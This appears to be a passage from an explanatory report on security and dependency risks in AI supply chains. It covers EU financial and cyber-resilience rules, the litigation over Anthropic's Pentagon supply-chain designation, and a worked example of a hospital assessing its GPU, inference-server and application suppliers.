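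Chips can be tracked without a secret circuit. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software to help data-centre operators verify where their chips are. Unlike a hidden control, the software is optional, and customers can examine its network traffic.

The US government has also questioned a supplier's control over its own product. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

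Courts have reached conflicting conclusions about the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The second ruling did not overturn the first because the designations rest on different laws, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

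The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry if a supplier could change or restrict a system during an operation. But any company that hosts a model or sends automatic updates can also change what its customers run, as CrowdStrike did when it mistakenly released a faulty update.

A customer can reduce this kind of dependence by controlling when changes take effect. If it downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the publisher can't alter that copy. A customer of a hosted model can ask for advance notice of changes and continued access to the old version, but it still relies on the supplier to provide both.

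### Dependencies that no single customer can see

A bank may know that it uses Amazon's cloud without knowing that most of its competitors do too. Financial regulators have the most developed system for finding such shared dependencies.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms since January 2025 to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. The register records which services support critical functions and how easily the firm could replace each supplier. Firms send their registers to supervisors, who can combine them to see how many firms depend on the same supplier.

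In November 2025, the European supervisors used the registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervisors can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes.

Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list, but European banks may still depend on Nvidia's GPUs. A bank that rents them from Amazon has a contract with Amazon, so Nvidia may not appear in the register. Registers are therefore good at revealing concentration among cloud companies but may miss it among their suppliers. The concentration index is far higher for chip manufacturing than for cloud services.

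In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a potential danger to the financial system. In October 2025, it examined how regulators could monitor this dependence and found that most were still at an early stage of doing so and lacked comparable data. The board can recommend what data regulators should collect, but it cannot compel suppliers to provide it.

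Scans can reveal some shared software that contract registers miss. Black Kite found 93 AI companies using the automation tool n8n with a flaw that attackers are known to have targeted. These were only about 0.5% of the companies it surveyed, but n8n often stores the passwords that connect AI to other systems, so a single attack method might give access to many of those systems.

Once a company or regulator has found a shared dependency, it can estimate the consequences of a failure. A company asks how long it could work without the supplier, what data an intruder could reach, and what could replace the service. Regulators also have to consider correlated losses, because a substitute that works for one bank may not have the capacity to serve every bank at once.

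### Watching for new flaws

An assessment starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, so customers also need a way to learn about new flaws. CVE records can arrive late. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which security problems took up to 392 days to reach a vulnerability database.

Developers' own discussions sometimes reveal attacks much sooner than the CVE catalogue does, so a company that watches only the catalogue can miss early warnings. When attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, users noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the public source code and reported it on GitHub. Developers of other programs that included the package then reported cryptocurrency miners running on their users' machines.

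Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The rule covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including products already on the market.

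The reporting duty applies only if the manufacturer knows of an attack. Most of the 114 driver flaws in Nvidia's September bulletin would not qualify, since no attacks on them are publicly known. But if Nvidia has confirmed that the attackers who breached NHN Cloud exploited a flaw in a driver it also supplies in the EU, it probably had to report that flaw, even though the attack took place in South Korea.

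Most of the act's other requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then need an SBOM for each product as part of their technical documentation, but they won't have to publish it. The act also doesn't prescribe a particular SBOM format or require VEX statements, as *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) points out. Customers who want an SBOM or VEX statements in a form they can use should ask for them in the contract.

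### A hospital with rented GPUs

Suppose a hospital uses an open AI model to draft discharge letters. It rents GPUs from one cloud company and runs the model on the inference server vLLM. Doctors use the model through an application from a company with 12 employees.

An SBOM generator finds vLLM, PyTorch and their packages. The hospital adds the GPU driver to the list by hand and asks the cloud company which version of the vGPU manager it runs. The hospital also checks that the hash of the model's weights matches the one the developer published. The cloud company provides a recent audit report, but the application company has no SBOM and no channel for reporting flaws.

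Better measures than CVE count give the hospital a different ranking of these suppliers. By CVE count, it would worry most about Nvidia, with more than 400 flaws in 2026, and least about the application company, which has none. The details in this table are invented, except for Nvidia's count.

| | GPU driver | Inference server | Letter application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's or project's flaws in 2026 | Over 400 | 30 | None |
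| Exposure | Programs on the hospital's own virtual machine | Any computer on the hospital's network | Anyone on the internet |
| Severity of a typical serious flaw, in context | 7.8 | 8.8 | Unknown |
| Time to fix | 30 days | 10 days | The company has no records |
| Isolation | Shares a GPU with other customers | On the same network as patient records | Has direct access to patient records |
| Substitute | Another cloud's GPUs, after some work | Other inference servers | Doctors write the letters themselves |

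The application is the most urgent concern because anyone on the internet can reach it, it can open patient records, and the company can't show that it fixes flaws. The application's lack of CVE records is not reassuring, because there is no sign that anyone has looked for flaws.

CVSS lets customers recalculate severity for their own circumstances. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code without logging in typically scores 9.8. If only computers on a hospital's network can reach the affected server, the score falls to 8.8. If the hospital has a whole GPU and its own virtual machine, it could judge that damage from the driver flaw CVE-2026-24187 would stay within that virtual machine, and lower the flaw's score from 8.8 to 7.8.

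Outsiders' lack of an account on the machine is not a reason to lower the driver flaw's score further. An intruder who took over vLLM would gain the ordinary account it runs under, which is all the driver flaw requires. Restricting access to the inference server therefore also makes the driver flaw harder to reach.

How well the hospital's data is isolated from other customers depends on which plan it buys. On the cheaper plan, customers share each GPU through vGPU software, and only the cloud company can fix a flaw in the vGPU manager. If a whole GPU costs $2.50 an hour and a half share costs $1.25, renting the whole GPU adds $900 over a 30-day month. The hospital would then no longer depend on the vGPU manager to keep other customers away from its data.

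To judge how quickly each supplier fixes flaws, the hospital should ask about every serious flaw of the past year, including those already repaired. A list of open flaws can be misleading because it leaves out the repaired ones. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that between 86% and 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 companies were more than 90 days old. As with Orca's unpatched alerts, a supplier that fixes most flaws quickly can still produce such a figure.

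A hypothetical supplier discovers ten flaws a month, fixes nine of them within a week and never fixes the tenth. After three years, it has 36 neglected flaws, 33 of them more than 90 days old, and about two others that it is still fixing. About 87% of its open flaws are therefore more than 90 days old, although it fixed nine out of ten within a week. The hospital needs to know both the supplier's typical repair time and which flaws remain open.

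The consequences of an outage are modest. If doctors send 300 letters a day and the model saves ten minutes on each, a day without it adds 50 hours of work. At $60 an hour, that is $3,000. A breach could cost far more. If the application can reach the records of 200,000 patients and the hospital spends $10 per patient afterwards, the total is $2 million, the cost of almost two years of outages.

A second cloud company would therefore be a poor use of the hospital's money, because it would prevent outages that cost little but put another copy of patients' data at risk. The hospital would do better to take the application off the public internet, limit the records it can open, let only the application contact the inference server, and rent a whole GPU. It should also require the application company to accept reports of flaws and to fix serious ones by a set deadline.

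The priorities would change if the hospital also used the model to find urgent cases among scans at night, when few specialists are on duty. An outage could then delay treatment, and a tested substitute might be worth the extra risk to the data. The hospital would have to repeat the assessment, even if its suppliers were the same and had reported no new flaws.
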